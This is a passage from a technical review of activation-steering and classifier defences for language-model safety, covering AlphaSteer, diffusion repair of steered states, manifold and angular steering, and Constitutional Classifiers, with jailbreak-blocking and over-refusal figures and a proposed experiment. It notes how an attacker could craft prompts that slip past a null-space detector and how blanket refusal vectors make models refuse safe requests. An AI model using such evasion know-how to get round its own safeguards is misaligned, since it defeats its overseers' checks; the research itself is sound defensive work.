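Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, concentrate on keeping harmless inputs unchanged. They replace the fixed steering vector with a matrix Δ, so that

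h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ sets the strength. They collect hidden states from benign prompts and find the directions in which those states have almost no content, called the null space. Δ responds only to the part of h that lies in those directions. For a benign prompt this part is close to zero, so Δh is too. Sheng and colleagues then fit Δ by least squares so that Δh is close to a refusal vector r for malicious prompts.

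For example, suppose benign states look like (7, 0), malicious ones like (7, 2), and r is (5, 0). A suitable matrix gives Δh = (2.5h₂, 0). With λ = 1, benign states don't move and malicious ones move to (12, 2).

The half-space formula uses w both to detect an unsafe state and to set the direction of the correction. AlphaSteer separates the two, using narrow directions only to detect malicious prompts and moving the state along a difference in means.

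The table compares AlphaSteer with adding the plain refusal vector to every prompt. The column for blocked attacks is an average over seven kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Steering | Attacks blocked | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48% | 92% | 81% |
| | Refusal vector | 100% | 4% | 65% |
| | AlphaSteer | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21% | 97% | 96% |
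| | Refusal vector | 100% | 72% | 1% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 25% | 82% | 79% |
| | Refusal vector | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79% | 79% |

These are the best combined results for safety and capability among the methods in this section. But the capability scores are high because AlphaSteer barely changes benign states, so they provide little evidence about the states it does change. The null-space condition applies only to benign inputs, and nothing requires h + λr to be a natural state or to satisfy a safety classifier.

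The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the benign sample. In the example, a new kind of harmless prompt with the state (7, 1) would receive half of the refusal vector. A full push could badly degrade the model's answer to such a prompt, judging by the plain vector, which cut Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 96% to 1%. An attacker would instead look for a harmful prompt with almost no content in the null space.

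### Adding noise and removing it

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, try to repair a steered state directly. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion natural hidden states. They call it a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). After ordinary steering, the repair works as follows:

1. The software rescales each coordinate to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.
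2. It mixes the steered state x with random noise ε in equal parts, giving 0.5x + 0.5ε.
3. The network estimates which way the noise lies, and the software moves the state a small distance the other way. It does this about 20 times, until the network treats the noise as gone.
4. The software restores the original scale and passes the result to the next layer.

The noise hides the fine detail of the steered state, and the network replaces it with detail common in natural states. Large-scale content, such as the topic or the steered concept, is more likely to remain.

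A simple case shows what this would do to a safety correction. If natural states were Gaussian and the network were perfect, the repair would on average keep a fraction

s / √(s² + 1)

of any deviation from the mean, where s is the natural standard deviation in that direction after rescaling. That is 99.5% for s = 10, 71% for s = 1 and 10% for s = 0.1. The repair therefore removes most of a change along a narrow direction, where the shortest correction often does much of its work.

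In the two-coordinate example, rescaling gives both coordinates a standard deviation of 1, so the repair keeps 71% of the correction. The average safety score falls from 4 to 2.8, and the added noise spreads the scores widely around it. Only 39% of the repaired states would still satisfy the constraint, compared with 25% of uncorrected natural states. The covariance-weighted correction would do no better, because its score also starts at 4 and shrinks by the same factor.

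Because the noise is random, the software could get around this by repeating the repair until the result passes the classifier, which would take about two and a half attempts on average in this example. It could also push the state towards higher values of b during each denoising step, much as image generators use a classifier to guide a picture towards a chosen subject. Neither method would guarantee a safe answer, since the classifier could still be wrong about the repaired state.

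Luo and colleagues tested the repair on ordinary steering. They boosted 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-8B, and a language model scored each output from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the feature and for fluency. Across steering strengths, the repair gave a better combination of the two scores. It did the same for three personality traits in the chat version of the model. For the trait "evil", steering alone at strength 2 and repaired steering at strength 3 both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, but the repaired answers expressed the trait more clearly. The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical hidden state.

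These results are good evidence that abnormal states cause some of the damage from strong steering, because the repair changes only the hidden state. But Luo and colleagues didn't test refusals or jailbreaks, and their steering had no constraint to check after the repair. GLP also models each token's state without the surrounding text, so it can turn a steered state into one that is natural for a different context. Luo and colleagues suggest giving GLP the original state as an extra input, which might reduce this problem.

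Repairing states that had not been steered, and so needed no repair, raised the language model's loss by 0.05 for the base version of Llama-8B and 0.09 for the chat version, or roughly 5% and 9% higher perplexity. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. The repair network for Llama-8B has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times per repaired token, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as Llama-8B needs to process the token. A safety system could limit the extra computation by repairing only the states it corrects.

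### Following a curve

If natural states lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them can pass through regions that contain no natural states. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's layer-28 states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays, this curve forms a loop. They then replaced the model's state with points along the curve or along a straight line between two days.

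The model's answer moved smoothly through the days in order along the curve. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle it sometimes went mostly to unrelated words. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the answer probabilities strayed from those the model produces naturally. Averaged over four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), they strayed 2.8 times as far along the straight line as along the curve.

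Both paths start and end at the same natural averages and differ only in between, so a correction that moves all the way to the average safe state would gain nothing from following the curve. But LiSeCo stops at the classifier's boundary, somewhere between typical unsafe and safe states, where the choice of path could make a large difference.

The tasks are far simpler than safety tasks. Each has a known order and a one-word answer, so the researchers know which averages to connect. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal and longer outputs remain untested. There may be no smooth series of natural states between compliance and refusal. Finlayson and colleagues found two basins separated by a ridge, which suggests that states halfway between them are rare.

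Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, remove the need for labelled averages and a known order. They train a network to place hidden states close together when they lead to similar answers, then follow the shortest path by that measure. On the same four tasks, this path gave more natural outputs than the fitted curve or the straight line for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. They don't claim that a true smooth manifold exists, only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful. Neither study includes a safety constraint, so neither can show whether one would still be met.

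### Keeping the length fixed

Some methods turn a hidden state without making it longer. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the state within a two-dimensional plane that contains the direction of the desired behaviour. This keeps the correction from making the state abnormally long, but the result can still be off-distribution, because almost every vector of normal length is unlike any natural state.

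Keeping the length fixed isn't always best for fluency either. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) rotated states in seven models to a fixed angle from a concept direction, then varied only their length. At the strongest setting, states 20% longer than the originals gave the lowest perplexity every time. Modest increases in length cut perplexity by up to a factor of 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more room for other information. Another possible reason is that the later layers' additions are smaller relative to a longer state, so their response to an unusual direction does less damage.

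### Detecting without correcting

Detecting harmful exchanges without correcting activations leaves the model's states unaltered. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) blocks jailbreaks with separate classifiers that check the user's prompt and the model's answer as it is generated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) adds a linear classifier that uses the model's hidden states. The model has already computed those states, so checking every exchange takes very little extra compute. Exchanges that this classifier flags go to a second stage, which combines the linear classifier with a separate language model and is the only stage that can block the answer.

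On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the original version. It needs about one fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checks every exchange. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

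Detection also allows a second check before anything is changed. In an earlier version of this system, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic for further checking, and nearly all of those exchanges went ahead unchanged. A correction method that acted on every first-stage flag would have altered hidden states in all of them. Cunningham and colleagues also average the classifier's scores over several consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't cause a whole answer to be flagged, whereas BarrierSteer can correct a state because of a single token.

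Blocking turns every false alarm into a refusal. D'Incà and colleagues tested SASA, which replaces flagged answers with a fixed refusal. With SASA, Gemma 3 refused 71% of safe images, compared with 1.3% under MARS. Chen and colleagues' rejection baseline similarly reduced Ministral-8B's MMLU score by more than half. The best argument for correcting instead of blocking is that a correction can leave a wrongly flagged answer intact.

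That argument for correction is stronger when the detector raises more false alarms. If a system flags only 1 exchange in 2,000, correction could spare very few users a mistaken refusal, and it would still put the model in altered states whose effects are uncertain. False alarms are likely to be more common for broader categories, such as insults or risky medical advice, where the line between safe and unsafe is less clear, so correction is more useful there.

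Regenerating the answer avoids both altered states and automatic refusals. D'Incà and colleagues also tested another method, ECSO, in which the model checks its own answer and writes a new one if it finds the first unsafe. The result depends on whether the model recognises that its answer is unsafe. Refusals of unsafe images rose from 0.2% to 37% on Molmo2 but stayed at 22.9% on Qwen3.5. A more direct option is to delete the flagged words, insert the opening of a refusal and let the model continue. Every later hidden state then comes from actual text, so it is natural even by the strictest definition. The model could still return to the harmful request, so the classifier would have to keep checking.

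### A fair comparison

None of these studies includes the control experiment described earlier, with a normal and an abnormal correction. A useful version would compare the plain shortest correction, the covariance-weighted one, and the plain one followed by GLP's repair, all with the same model, layer and classifier.

All three must end with the same classifier score. Aparin and Gaintseva adjust the strength of some methods by repeated search until the average concept scores match. The same approach would work here, but matching the score for each state separately would be better, because two methods with the same average can differ greatly on individual tokens. The researchers should measure the score after the repair and strengthen the correction if the score falls short of the target. They should also report how often no strength reaches the target, because leaving out those cases would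 make the repair look better than it is.

The experiment needs two stages. In the first, the researchers record flagged states from a fixed set of texts and apply all three corrections to each state, so that every method starts from the same point. In the second, the model writes complete answers under each correction. These answers soon diverge, but only they can show whether small errors build up. The prompts should include jailbreaks and harmless requests that the classifier wrongly flags.

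For every answer, the researchers would record:

| Measurement | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Departure from the normal range | Compare each corrected state with natural states from similar texts, one principal direction at a time |
| Later-layer safety score | Apply a second classifier several layers after the correction |
| Coherence | Have people or a separate model rate fluency and relevance without seeing which correction was used |
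| Harm | Label the same answer as harmful, a refusal, a useful safe answer or nonsense |

Luo and colleagues suggest that a high error from GLP's network could also identify unusual states. This error would be a useful further measure of departure from the normal range, but it would favour the repaired correction if the same network made the repair and measured the result. The researchers should therefore train a second network on different texts for the measurement.

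If abnormal states cause the damage, the plain correction should produce the most nonsense. If the model gives fluent but harmful answers under the repaired correction while the score at the corrected layer stays safe, the plain correction was probably preventing harm by disrupting the model.

Random variation could hide these differences. With 400 answers per method, a 10% rate of nonsense has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a difference between 10% and 12% could easily be due to chance. BarrierSteer's results also varied greatly between training runs, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with several separately trained classifiers. They should also run a new adaptive attack against each correction, because prompts optimised against the plain correction may fail against the others for reasons unrelated to how normal the states are.
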